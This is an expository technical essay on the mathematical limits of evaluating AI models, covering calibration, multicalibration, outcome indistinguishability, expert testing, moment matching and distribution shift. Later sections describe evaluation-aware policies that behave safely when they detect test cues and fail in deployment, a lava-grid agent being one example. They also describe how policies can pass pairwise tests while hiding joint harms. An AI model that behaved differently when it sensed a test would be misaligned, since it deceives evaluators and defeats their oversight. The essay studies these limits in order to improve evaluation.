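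Calibration imposes few equations compared with the number of unknowns in a policy. If a test has 1,000 equally frequent questions and the model can state nine probabilities (10%, 20% and so on up to 90%), its policy has 8,000 free numbers, and calibration imposes nine equations on them. If 300 of the answers are yes, the calibrated policies form a set with at least 7,991 dimensions.

A stated probability of 0% or 100% is much more informative than one in between, because its errors all go in the same direction and can't cancel. A calibrated model is therefore always right when it assigns either probability.

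If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry one. Similarly, a language model that answers 80% of questions correctly and always claims to be 80% sure is calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

If forecasts are calibrated, no way of basing decisions on them does better on average than treating them as the true probabilities. Gopalan and Hu prove this in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a survey of recent work, and give the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting wet without one. This person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. With a constant forecast of 30%, they should carry it every day, and their average loss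 is 0.07. With the perfect forecast, the loss is zero.

### What an accuracy score adds

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The perfect rain forecaster scores 0, and the one who always says 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) recommend the Brier score over calibration as a test of expertise. They use the fact that the score is the sum of two terms. The first is a calibration error that uses squared gaps instead of absolute ones. The second, *refinement*, is the average variance of the outcomes among cases with the same forecast.

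For a calibrated forecaster the calibration error is zero and the refinement term is the average of v(1 − v). If the event happens 30% of the time, calibrated forecasts must average 0.3, so

Brier score = 0.3 − E[v²] = 0.21 − Var(v).

A calibrated forecaster's score therefore shows how widely the stated probabilities vary. A score of 0.21 means they don't vary at all, so the forecaster always says 30%. A score of 0 means every forecast is certain and right. A score between these extremes can come from many different sets of forecasts. A forecaster who says 0% on half the days and 60% on the rest gets the same score, 0.12, as one who says 15% on four days in five and 90% on the fifth. A farmer who can work only when the risk of rain is below 10% could work half the time with the first set of forecasts and never with the second.

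You can't tell from the score alone whether better forecasts were possible. Nobody who forecasts fair coin tosses can expect a score below 0.25, however much they know. Gopalan and Hu split the expected score into the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities, and the randomness that would remain even if the forecaster knew them. This randomness is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events, so the difference between two forecasters' expected scores shows whose forecasts are closer to the true probabilities.

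### Nearly calibrated forecasts

Real models are at best approximately calibrated, and the usual calibration error is a poor measure of how close they come. Suppose a test has two equally common questions, one with the answer no and the other with the answer yes. A model that gives yes a probability of 50% on both has a calibration error of zero. If it instead gives 49.9% on the first and 50.1% on the second, its forecasts are slightly better, but its calibration error rises to 49.9 points, because the answer is never yes at 49.9% and always yes at 50.1%. Binning the forecasts makes the error depend on the number of bins. With ten equal bins the error is still 49.9 points, but with eleven it is zero, because both forecasts fall into the middle bin.

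One remedy that Gopalan and Hu describe is the *smooth calibration error*, the largest value of |E[w(v)(y − v)]| over all weight functions w whose values and slope both stay between −1 and 1. Because w can't change sharply between 49.9% and 50.1%, the error in the example is only about 0.05 points.

Even complete data on forecasts and outcomes may not show how far a model is from being calibrated. Suppose a model forecasts 40% for half of the cases and 60% for the rest, but the event happens 50% of the time in both groups. The nearest calibrated forecast might be 50% for every case, which changes each forecast by 10 points. But all the error might come from a sixth of the cases. In half of those, the model forecasts 40% and the event always happens, and in the other half it forecasts 60% and the event never happens. Changing only those forecasts to 50% would make the model calibrated, with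 an average change of 1.7 points across all cases. An evaluator has to look at the inputs to tell these possibilities apart.

### Calibration within groups

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of a disease for every patient. If the true rate is 10% in one half of the population and 50% in the other, the model is calibrated overall, but its forecasts are 20 percentage points too high for the first group and 20 points too low for the second.

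*Multicalibration*, introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), rules this out for a chosen collection of groups. The model must satisfy

Σ D(x) π(v | x) (y(x) − v) = 0 for every group G and every stated probability v,

where the sum now runs only over members of G. Ten groups and nine probabilities give 90 equations. A weaker condition, *multiaccuracy*, is that the average forecast in each group equals the group's true rate, which takes only one equation per group.

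Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, study models that are multiaccurate and also calibrated overall. They show that this combination takes little more computation to achieve than multiaccuracy alone and is enough for some purposes, including near-optimal decisions under the kinds of loss used in linear and logistic regression. But it does not imply multicalibration. In the following example, the two groups are equally large and the model gives each forecast to half of each group.

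| Forecast | Rate in group A | Rate in group B | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Average: 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model is calibrated overall and right on average in each group, but its forecasts are too extreme for group A and not extreme enough for group B.

Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups in the collection. Suppose a condition affects all young women and all old men but no young men or old women, and these four groups are equally large. A model that predicts 50% for everyone is calibrated for women, men, the young and the old, but it doesn't distinguish people who have the condition from people who don't. The 2017 paper proves that, for any collection of large groups, some multicalibrated model is only slightly more complex than the rules that define the groups. A model can therefore be multicalibrated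 without capturing the process that produces the outcomes, however complex that process is.

### Outcome indistinguishability

In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues generalise these conditions. Take a patient's file and attach either the patient's real outcome y or a simulated outcome ỹ, which is 1 with the probability that the model forecasts. A test A looks at the file and the outcome and outputs 1 or 0. The forecasts are acceptable if, for every test in a chosen family,

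|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

In other words, no test in the family can tell reality from the model's simulation with an advantage of more than ε. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits forecasts of five-year survival, and they distinguish four levels of access to the model:

- With *no access*, the board sees only the file and the outcome. Passing all such tests is equivalent to multiaccuracy for a closely related collection of groups.
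- With *sample access*, the board also sees the forecast for that patient, so it can check whether patients with a forecast of 80% survive 80% of the time. This level is equivalent to multicalibration.
- With *oracle access*, the board can ask for forecasts about other patients, for example to see how the model treats similar cases.
- With *code access*, the board can read the program itself.

Oracle access helps only if the board chooses its questions after seeing the patient's file. If it asks all its questions beforehand and keeps t bits of notes, there are 2ᵗ possible sets of notes. Each set turns the board's procedure into an ordinary sample-access test, so a larger family of those tests would work just as well.

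Questions about the patient at hand can be much more powerful. Dwork and colleagues construct a series of increasingly hard computing problems in which a quick test can check the model's forecasts on one problem by using its forecasts on the previous one. A model that passes every test must be able to solve the hardest problem, although no single test could solve it. The proof relies on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a model, because a record of its past forecasts supports only weaker tests.

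The levels also differ in how complex a model must be to pass. For no access and sample access, a model about 1/ε² times the size of the tests is enough, whatever the real process is. For oracle access, the size that Dwork and colleagues can guarantee is enough grows exponentially with 1/ε², and for code access it grows doubly exponentially.

A model that passes every efficient test can still give every patient the wrong probability. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can distinguish the two groups from their files. A forecast of 50% for every patient then passes all efficient tests, yet each forecast is off by 50 points. If the family of tests included one for every possible subset of patients, even the no-access level would force the forecasts close to the true probabilities. But there are far too many subsets to test, and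 nobody can measure an individual's probability by repeated observation because each patient's five-year survival is observed only once.

### Can a test tell an expert from a bluffer?

Economists and statisticians have studied whether any test can distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from one who knows nothing. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a calibration test can't. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

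The forecasts have to be random. If they followed a fixed rule, it might rain exactly on the days when the forecast was below 50%, and every forecast would then be off by at least 50 points. If the forecast is random, the weather can't depend on the number the forecaster is about to draw. Gopalan and Hu report that the calibration error of Foster and Vohra's method shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/3) over T days, so reducing it tenfold takes at most about a thousand times as many days.

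A pass mark on the Brier score doesn't solve the problem. If the mark is below 0.25, an expert who correctly gives fair coin tosses a probability of 50% will fail. If it is 0.25 or higher, anyone who says 50% every day will pass.

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proves that every test of this kind has the same weakness, which is that a forecaster can pass it without knowing how the outcomes are generated. Suppose a test looks at a finite series of forecasts and outcomes, and gives a forecaster who states the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the true process is. The test can be treated as a game in which nature chooses the outcomes and the forecaster tries to pass. A forecaster who knew the probabilities with which nature chooses could pass at least 95% of the time by stating them. The minimax theorem then implies that a forecaster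 who knows only the test has a single random strategy that passes about 95% of the time against every possible sequence of outcomes. Shmaya (2008) extended the result to infinite sequences, for essentially any test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made.

These theorems assume that the bluffer knows the test in advance, learns each outcome before making the next forecast and has unlimited computing power. An AI model that answers a fixed list of questions usually gets no feedback on outcomes between answers, so it can't use Foster and Vohra's strategy. It can still state the average if it has that information.

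The theorems also concern forecasts, not conduct in general. Sandroni's argument requires a test that passes true forecasts of any process, so outcomes alone can never count against the forecaster. An evaluator who tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests doesn't have to meet that requirement, and can fail every policy with a high rate of harmful responses, however the policy randomises.

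### Ways around the impossibility

A tester can demand more than daily forecasts. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) requires the expert to announce a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every possible future, including those that never happen. The test almost never rejects the true theory, but every random method of inventing theories is certain to fail it on all outcome sequences except a "topologically small" set. One version rejects false theories after finitely many outcomes.

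However, a topologically small set can have a high probability. The sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads converges to ½ form such a set, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. So Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that their test is likely to catch a bluffer. They also note that, for any finite list of processes, a bluffer can find a strategy that is very likely to pass whichever of them generates the data.

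Knowing something about the process also helps the tester. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a test of ordinary forecasts that a bluffer can't manipulate if the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability.

Another approach compares several forecasters. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes Feinberg and Stewart's *cross-calibration* test, which checks calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. If one forecaster says 30% and another says 70% on the same days, the frequency of rain on those days can't match both. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, whatever the others do. If such a forecaster takes part, a bluffer has a chance of passing only for a topologically small set of processes. The same caution applies to this result.

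Limits on computing power may also prevent bluffers from fooling a test. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) construct a fast test and a process for which any bluffer who can fool the test must be able to solve extremely hard computing problems. This doesn't help calibration tests, which bluffers can pass with efficient algorithms.

Finally, a tester can try to design a contract that only forecasters with real expertise would sign. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) shows that this is impossible if expertise means already knowing the probabilities, because any contract that every expert would accept also attracts every bluffer. Such a contract can work if expertise means being able to find things out.

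Here is their example with dollar amounts added. Suppose a treatment has either a 75% or a 25% chance of success, and an expert can spend $5 on a pilot study that points to the correct figure three times in four. The contract pays $45 for naming the less likely outcome, success or failure, but charges a $100 penalty if that outcome happens. A bluffer who considers both figures equally plausible has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so he expects to lose $5 and declines. An expert with the same initial beliefs can run the pilot study, which lowers the chance of paying the penalty to 37.5%, and expects to gain $2.50 after the cost of the study. A bluffer who is already confident of one figure will still accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter every bluffer and still attract every expert.

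## Can a finite set of tests cover a whole class of harms?

An evaluator who can't determine the whole policy may still want to know the rate of every harm in a stated class, such as everything a regulator has prohibited. A finite set of statistics is enough, even for an infinite class, if each harm in the class is close to some weighted sum of the measured test functions.

### Approximating a harm with measured tests

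Let h be a harm and f₁, f₂ and so on the measured test functions. Suppose some choice of weights satisfies

|h(x, y) − (w₀ + w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …)| ≤ d for every prompt x and response y.

Averaging can't increase the gap, so the harm rate is within d of w₀ + w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …. If the evaluator knows each statistic Sₖ only to within eₖ, the calculated rate can be wrong by at most

d + |w₁|e₁ + |w₂|e₂ + ….

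Certificates give tighter limits once the results are in. But d doesn't depend on the results, so an evaluator can use this rule to work out which harms a test covers before running it.

For example, suppose a grader scores each response from 0 to 1 for its usefulness to a criminal, and the evaluator measures the share of responses in each of ten equal bands. People may disagree about how much harm a given score represents, so let the class contain every function of the score with values between 0 and 1 and a slope between −1 and 1. Within a band, such a function stays within 0.05 of its midpoint value, so d is 0.05 for the whole class. With w₀ = ½, the other weights lie between −½ and ½. If each share is accurate to 1 percentage point, measurement error adds at most 10 × ½ × 0.01 = 0.05. Ten statistics therefore give the average of each function in this infinite class to within 0.10.

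Twenty bands would halve d to 0.025. But if each share were still accurate only to 1 point, the measurement error could reach 0.10, so the total would be worse.

A harm that begins abruptly at a score of 0.55 is outside the class. Any constant differs from it by at least ½ somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6, so the rule gives no useful answer. Moving a band edge to 0.55 would reduce d to zero.

*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of the rule for comparing two distributions, such as the outputs of a tested model and a trusted one. If the two differ by at most Δ on every test function, and the absolute values of the weights add up to r, their harm rates differ by at most 2d + rΔ. The approximation error d counts twice because it can have opposite signs for the two distributions.

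A better approximation often needs larger weights, which magnify Δ. This becomes a serious problem when responses have many independent features. Zhang and colleagues show that the test functions a single artificial neuron can compute determine a distribution completely. But for data with D coordinates, the guaranteed limit on the difference in any bounded, slowly changing function shrinks only like Δ^(2/(D+3)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing that limit tenfold requires Δ to fall a hundredfold with one coordinate and ten-billionfold with 17.

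### Matching an expert's averages

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, such as a human driver, when nobody can write down the reward the expert is pursuing. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats this as matching averages. If the learner and the expert have the same average for every function in a class, and the unknown reward belongs to that class, then the learner gets the same average reward as the expert. The same reasoning applies to harms, since a reward function can subtract a point whenever a harm occurs.

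In practice the match is only approximate, and the effect of a small mismatch depends on which averages the learner matches. *Reward moments* are averages, over complete runs, of functions of the current situation and action. *Q-value moments* use functions that give the expected total reward over the rest of the task after a particular action. For off-policy Q-value moments, the learner chooses actions in situations recorded from the expert's runs. For on-policy Q-value moments, the learner acts for itself and the expert provides the action it would have taken in each situation.

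The table gives the largest loss, up to constant factors, for a task of T steps with an average mismatch of ε per step on a fixed scale.

| Averages matched | What the learner needs | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward moments | Recordings of the expert, and its own runs | εT |
| Off-policy Q-value moments | Recordings of the expert only | εT² |
| On-policy Q-value moments | Its own runs, and an expert to consult | εHT |

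H is an upper bound on how much one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. It is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover.

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cliff. The expert never falls, and a learner that falls on the first step stays at the bottom for the rest of the run, losing a point per step. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the learner falls in 10% of runs. The expert's recordings include no time at the bottom, so an off-policy comparison finds a mismatch of 0.1 on one step and none on the other 99, an average of 0.001. Yet the learner loses an average of about 10 points per run. A comparison of complete runs includes the time spent at the bottom, so an average mismatch of 0.001 in that comparison would limit the average loss to about 0.1 points.

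An evaluator who grades single replies to recorded conversations is in much the same position as the off-policy learner. A low error rate on that test is weak evidence about long tasks in which one mistake can spoil everything after it. Complete runs provide better evidence, but they require a realistic environment and make training harder. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, a learner matching reward moments may have to search 10²⁰ runs, while one matching Q-values has only 200 options to compare.

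These limits assume exact knowledge of the expert's averages. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) shows how a learner can go wrong when those averages are estimated from a small number of recordings. In the paper's example, the expert always takes the same action, which leads to either of two places with equal probability. If one place happens to appear more often in the recordings, a learner that tries to match the observed frequencies will sometimes take the wrong action to reproduce that imbalance.

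With N recorded runs of T steps each, the worst-case loss from matching the observed averages is proportional to T/√N. For copying the expert's action in each recorded situation, it is proportional to T²/N. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the loss to the smaller of T^1.5/N and T/√N by replaying the expert's actions many times in a simulator, which averages out some of the chance variation. For 100 steps and 10,000 runs, the formulas give 1 for both older methods and 0.1 for the newer one, leaving out constants and the number of possible situations.

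### Three decisions that look random in pairs

The results for imitation learning hold only if the class contains the right functions. Tests of individual decisions or small groups of decisions can miss a pattern that involves the whole run.

Suppose an agent holds three fragments of a password and decides in each run whether to disclose (1) or withhold (0) each one. If it chooses 000, 011, 101 or 110 with equal probability, it discloses each fragment half the time. Any two decisions come out as 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, like two independent fair coin flips. But the first two decisions determine the third, because the number of disclosures is always even.

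This agent never discloses the whole password. An agent that tossed three coins would disclose it in 12.5% of runs, and one that chose evenly among 001, 010, 100 and 111 would disclose it in 25%. All three agents have identical statistics for each decision and each pair of decisions.

The approximation rule gives the same range. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three decisions, the weighted sum

⅛ − ¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)

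uses only single decisions and pairs. It is ⅛ above the harm when the number of disclosures is even and ⅛ below it when the number is odd, so d = ⅛. Its average is 12.5% for all three agents, and the rule therefore allows any harm rate from 0% to 25%.

The example extends to any number of decisions. *Poly logarithmic independence fools bounded depth boolean circuits* describes a policy that picks at random, with equal probability, from all sequences of n decisions with an even number of 1s. Any n − 1 of the decisions look like independent fair coin tosses, but together they determine the remaining one. With 50 decisions, an evaluator could measure the joint behaviour of all of the more than a quadrillion groups of up to 49 decisions and find no difference from coin tossing.

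One more statistic, the share of runs with an odd number of 1s, would expose this policy. But a policy could use the same trick on any subset of its decisions, so the evaluator would have to know which subset to check. Cryptographers use the trick to split a secret bit among n people so that any n − 1 of them together learn nothing about it.

### Harms that small groups of decisions leave open

Few harms depend on whether a number is odd or even, but more ordinary ones can cause the same difficulty. In *Bounded Indistinguishability and the Complexity of Recovering Secrets*, Bogdanov, Ishai and colleagues (2016) prove that the approximation rule has an exact converse for runs of yes-or-no decisions. If a harm is either present or absent in each run, and no weighted sum of test functions that each involve at most k decisions comes within d of it on every run, then two policies exist that agree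 on every group of k decisions but have harm rates that differ by more than 2d.

One such harm is "at least one failure in the run", where a run consists of n decisions. Bogdanov and colleagues use known results on polynomials to show that an evaluator must measure groups of √n decisions, up to a constant factor, to cover this harm. To cover "failures on most decisions", the groups must contain a fixed fraction of all n decisions.

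Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions per run and fails on each of them 1% of the time. The share of runs with at least one failure could be anywhere from 1%, if all the failures coincide, to 100%, if no two ever do. Suppose the evaluator also finds that any two decisions fail together 0.01% of the time, as they would if they were independent. If all the decisions were independent, 63.4% of runs would contain at least one failure, but the measurements are consistent with anything from 50.5% to 99.0%. At the lower end, 49.5% of runs contain two failures and 1% contain one. At the upper end, 99% of runs contain one failure and 0.01% contain 100.

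It is much easier to measure this harm directly, by recording whether each run contains a failure. The indirect approach matters only for harms that nobody thought to measure.

### Simple harms and limited independence

Stronger conclusions are possible if every small group of decisions looks like a set of independent fair coin flips. Braverman (2009), in *Poly-logarithmic independence fools AC0 circuits*, considers harms that a shallow logic circuit can detect. Such a circuit combines the decisions through a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, each with any number of inputs.

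If every group of r decisions looks like r fair coins, the harm rate must be within ε of its value for a fully independent series of coin tosses, provided that r is at least

(log(m/ε))^O(L²),

where m is the number of gates, L is the number of layers and O(L²) means at most a constant times L². For a fixed number of layers, r grows much more slowly than the size of the circuit. The even-number policy doesn't contradict the theorem, because a shallow circuit needs exponentially many gates to check whether a long series contains an even number of 1s. A policy that looks like coin tossing in small groups can therefore differ from it substantially only in ways that no small, shallow circuit can detect.

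The proof starts from the fact that a polynomial has exactly the same average under both distributions if each of its terms involves at most r decisions. Braverman then approximates the circuit by such a polynomial. One known construction agrees with the circuit on almost every run but can be wildly wrong on the rest. A slightly larger circuit can flag the bad runs, and a second polynomial approximates that flag well on average. Multiplying the first polynomial by one minus the second suppresses the errors. The result doesn't have to be close to the circuit on every run, which is why the theorem can cover "at least one failure" with groups much smaller than √n.

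*On Polynomial Approximations to AC0* (2016) reports a later improvement of the exponent from O(L²) to O(L). The theorem is still far from practical use on any real agent. For a circuit with 1,000 gates in three layers and ε = 0.1, Braverman's explicit formula requires groups of more than 10⁶⁰ decisions, though the true requirement may be much smaller.

Small departures from independence also matter. Braverman also showed that groups of decisions that only nearly look like fair coins are good enough if the deviation is below ε/(2nʳ). With 1,000 decisions and r = 10, the deviation must be less than one part in 10³⁰. *A Counterexample to the Generalized Linial-Nisan Conjecture* (2011) shows that a much looser notion of near-independence isn't enough in general.

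Finally, the theorem covers only comparisons with fair coins, which an agent's decisions rarely resemble. *Bounded Indistinguishability for Simple Sources* (Bogdanov, Dinesh and colleagues, 2021) examines when any two policies that agree on small groups of decisions must also have about the same chance of at least one failure. If every decision is the parity of some set of random bits, groups of eight are enough to determine that chance to within 1 percentage point in all sufficiently long runs. But policies generated by small decision trees can agree on groups of around √n decisions and still have very different chances of at least one failure. To rely on groups of eight, an evaluator would need evidence that the agent's decisions have this parity structure.

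### A short list of responses can satisfy many tests

Richter's theorem implies that K + 1 responses to a prompt are enough to reproduce K statistics exactly. If the evaluator tolerates small errors, a much shorter list may do. Draw m responses at random from the original policy and build a substitute that only ever repeats one of these. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of K test functions with values between 0 and 1 changes its average by t or more is at most 2K exp(−2mt²), which is below 1 if

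m > ln(2K)/(2t²).

So some list of that length must satisfy every test. For a million test functions and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, about 2,900 stock responses are enough.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove a similar result for infinitely many tests. A GAN trains one neural network to produce data such as images, and a second, the discriminator, to distinguish them from real ones. Each setting of the discriminator's parameters is a different test. If the discriminator has p parameters and its output doesn't change too sharply with them, some list of about p/ε² images (ignoring logarithmic factors) matches the real distribution to within ε on every test. For 10,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, that is around a million images, even if the real distribution contains far more.

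Giving the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because its limited size prevents it from noticing the lack of variety. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a small difference on a restricted family of tests may mean that two distributions are close or that the tests are too weak to separate them. Outcome indistinguishability likewise depends on the choice of tests.

Comparing responses with each other can be far more effective than adding test functions. If a model picks uniformly at random from 2,900 stock responses, an evaluator who samples 64 responses has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one twice. A model that writes a fresh essay every time would almost never repeat itself. The share of identical pairs isn't linear in the policy, so the argument for the short list doesn't apply to it.

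### How the choice of statistics can determine the answer

If the evaluator allows for every possible policy, a poor choice of statistics widens the bounds on a harm but doesn't make them false. A poor choice is more dangerous when the evaluator assumes that the policy belongs to a small class and uses the statistics to pick a member. If that assumption is wrong, the evaluator can pick very different members depending on which statistics they use.

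Suppose a model always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest. An evaluator samples each prompt twice but assumes that all prompts have the same failure rate q. The estimate of q then depends on which of three reasonable statistics the evaluator matches. Matching the average number of failures gives q = 10%. Matching the share of prompts with two failures gives q² = 0.1, so q is about 32%. Matching the share with at least one failure gives 1 − (1 − q)² = 0.1, so q is about 5%.

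A less scrupulous evaluator could get any answer by choosing the test function. For example, the function could give 0 for no failures, w for one and 1 for two. Its true average is 0.1 whatever w is, because this model never fails exactly once on a prompt. Under the assumed class, the average would be 2wq(1 − q) + q². Equating this to 0.1 gives q = 2% as the only solution if w is 2.54, and q = 50% if w is −0.3.

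In *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching*, Andrews and Sanders (2026) prove that this freedom is quite general. They study economic models that don't fit the data exactly at any parameter values. Under mild conditions, a researcher who knows the distribution of the data can make any desired parameter values the unique solution by choosing a suitable finite set of moments. The researcher starts with a test function whose average under the data differs from its average under the model at those parameter values, then subtracts a multiple of L − 1, where L is the probability of an outcome in the data divided by its probability in that model. The right multiple makes the two averages equal. Adding more functions of this kind eliminates any other solutions.

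Andrews and Sanders apply this to a model of how shops change their prices, with two unknown parameters. Even when they used ordinary statistics, pairs of averages of the first eight powers of the price changes, the estimates varied by much more than the reported statistical uncertainty. They then constructed statistics to produce 12 different pairs of parameter values, and the estimates came close to those targets. For one parameter, the number of products a shop sells, the median standard error was only 9.7% larger than that of maximum likelihood, the most precise standard method when the model is correct. Small standard errors therefore don't protect against a biased choice of statistics.

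One remedy they discuss is to commit to the moments before seeing the data, as medical researchers do when they register the analysis plan for a trial. This prevents researchers from searching for statistics that give the answer they prefer, which AI coding tools have made much easier. It works less well with familiar data, because researchers can't easily show that earlier results didn't influence their choice. An AI developer who has already run a test informally would have the same difficulty.

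Committing in advance doesn't correct a false assumption either. In the example, an evaluator who had committed to the average would still wrongly conclude that every prompt fails 10% of the time.

Researchers can also commit to reporting some statistics they won't use to fit the model, and check whether the fitted model predicts them. At q = 10%, the evaluator's assumption implies that 18% of prompts will have exactly one failure. The test would find no such prompts, which would show that the prompts don't all have the same failure rate.

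## What if the test inputs differ from the inputs in use?

A limit on a model's harm rate, such as one from a certificate, applies only to the tested inputs, in the proportions tested. Users send those inputs in other proportions, and they also send untested inputs, for which the statistics don't constrain the policy at all. To apply the limit to the model in use, an evaluator needs a fact or an assumption that links the test inputs to the inputs users send.

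### Carrying a limit over to use

One kind of link concerns how often each input appears. Let D(x) be the frequency of input x in the test, Q(x) its frequency in use, and p(x) the probability that the model responds to it harmfully. The harm rate in the test is r = Σ D(x) p(x), and the harm rate in use is Σ Q(x) p(x). Suppose no tested input is more than c times as frequent in use as in the test, and a share u of deployment inputs never appears in the test. Then

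harm rate in use ≤ cr + u,

because each tested input contributes at most c times as much harm as before, and the untested inputs contribute at most u.

If the harm rate in the test is 0.1%, c is 10 and u is 2%, the harm rate in use is at most 3%. Even if the model never caused harm in the test, the limit would still be 2%.

This works well for a machine with a small set of possible inputs. For a chatbot, u is close to 1 if we compare prompts word for word, because nearly every long prompt is new. So the evaluator has to sort prompts into kinds and assume that the model treats a new prompt much as it treats tested prompts of the same kind. This assumption about the policy could be wrong. The forecasts of rare failures described earlier instead assume that the test inputs and the inputs in use come from the same distribution.

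### Two policies that agree on every test

A model might respond to signs that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what an evaluator can conclude about such a model. It defines an *evaluation regime* as a test procedure that can produce only a finite set of *histories*, or exchanges between the evaluator and the model. An *alignment hypothesis* specifies how the model would behave in every possible exchange, for example by naming the goal it pursues. A hypothesis is *verifiable* under a regime if no other hypothesis would give the same distribution of test data.

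A model is *evaluation-aware* if its policy depends on a signal that carries some information about the regime, such as the format of the questions. A model that performs better on a familiar question format counts, even if it does no reasoning about tests.

His Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes the model only on a finite set of histories.
- The hypotheses under consideration include some whose policies can depend on the signal.
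- Two of the hypotheses give policies that coincide on all the tested histories but differ on others.

Under these assumptions, no test within the regime can tell the two hypotheses apart, because two policies that respond identically to everything in the test give every possible set of results the same probability.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption, which states that two policies differ only on inputs outside the test. The proof doesn't use the second assumption, which only makes the third more plausible. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative and says it is not a universal impossibility result. Whether it applies to a realistic model depends on whether that model could have a policy that passes the test and misbehaves elsewhere. For instance, if the evaluator knew that the model was a machine with very few internal states, a long enough test could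 rule out such policies, and the theorem would not apply.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that crosses a 10 × 10 grid containing lava. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surround the bridge over the lava. In use, half the layouts have no guardrails. He compares a policy that avoids the lava everywhere with one that follows the safe path when it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. He ran each policy 100,000 times in each setting.

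| Policy | Failures on test layouts | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut if there are no guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The second policy must have failed on about 97% of the layouts without guardrails, so testing it on just one of those layouts would probably have exposed it. More runs with guardrails would not have helped. Santos-Grueiro wrote this policy by hand, so the simulation shows how much policies with matching test results can differ, but not how often training produces a policy like this. A second demonstration, with a small language model, confirms that developers can train one on purpose.

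### When the inputs give little away

If a model's inputs carried no information about whether it was being tested, its behaviour could not depend on that. Santos-Grueiro extends this to small amounts of information. Let I be the *mutual information* between the inputs and the setting, when test and use are equally likely in advance. It measures how much the inputs reduce an observer's uncertainty about the setting, from 0 if they reveal nothing to ln 2, or about 0.69, if they settle the matter. For any behaviour, the rates in the test and in use then differ by at most

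√(2I).

If I = 0.02, the difference is at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

The model's response depends on the setting only through the inputs, so it carries at most I of information about the setting. If a behaviour is v more frequent in one setting than in the other, observing whether it occurs gives at least v²/2 of information about the setting. Together, these bounds prove that v²/2 is at most I.

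A limit of twenty percentage points is loose for a serious harm, and it tightens slowly as I falls. Reducing it to one point requires an I of at most 0.00005. The limit is tighter when the harm never occurs in the test. Any occurrence would then show for certain that the model was in use, and a certain sign carries more information than an uncertain one. The same reasoning gives a harm rate in use of at most 2I/ln 2, which is about 5.8% when I is 0.02. Guaranteeing a rate below 0.1% requires an I below about 0.00035.

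The bound also covers ordinary differences, such as a test with more chemistry questions than users ask. The bound can be hard to apply because I is hard to measure. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes the problem in the same terms, but does not claim that anyone can estimate this information directly or eliminate it in practice. It is easier to show that I is large. If a model labels inputs as "test" or "use", the label is a behaviour, so √(2I) must be at least the difference in how often it labels inputs "test" in the two settings.

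### A condition that test inputs rarely meet

The inputs can also differ for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that was tested on data with little snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Similarly, a benchmark may contain few prompts in toxic language, while some users write in it most of the time.

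Let ε be the share of test inputs that meet such a condition, δ the share of deployment inputs that do, and L the amount by which the condition raises the model's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava compares this model with a safe one that responds identically whenever the condition is absent. The evaluator draws m test inputs at random and uses the results to estimate the average loss in use. Whatever the method, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no less than

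(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that none of the m inputs meets the condition. When that happens, both models produce the same results and the evaluator has to guess.

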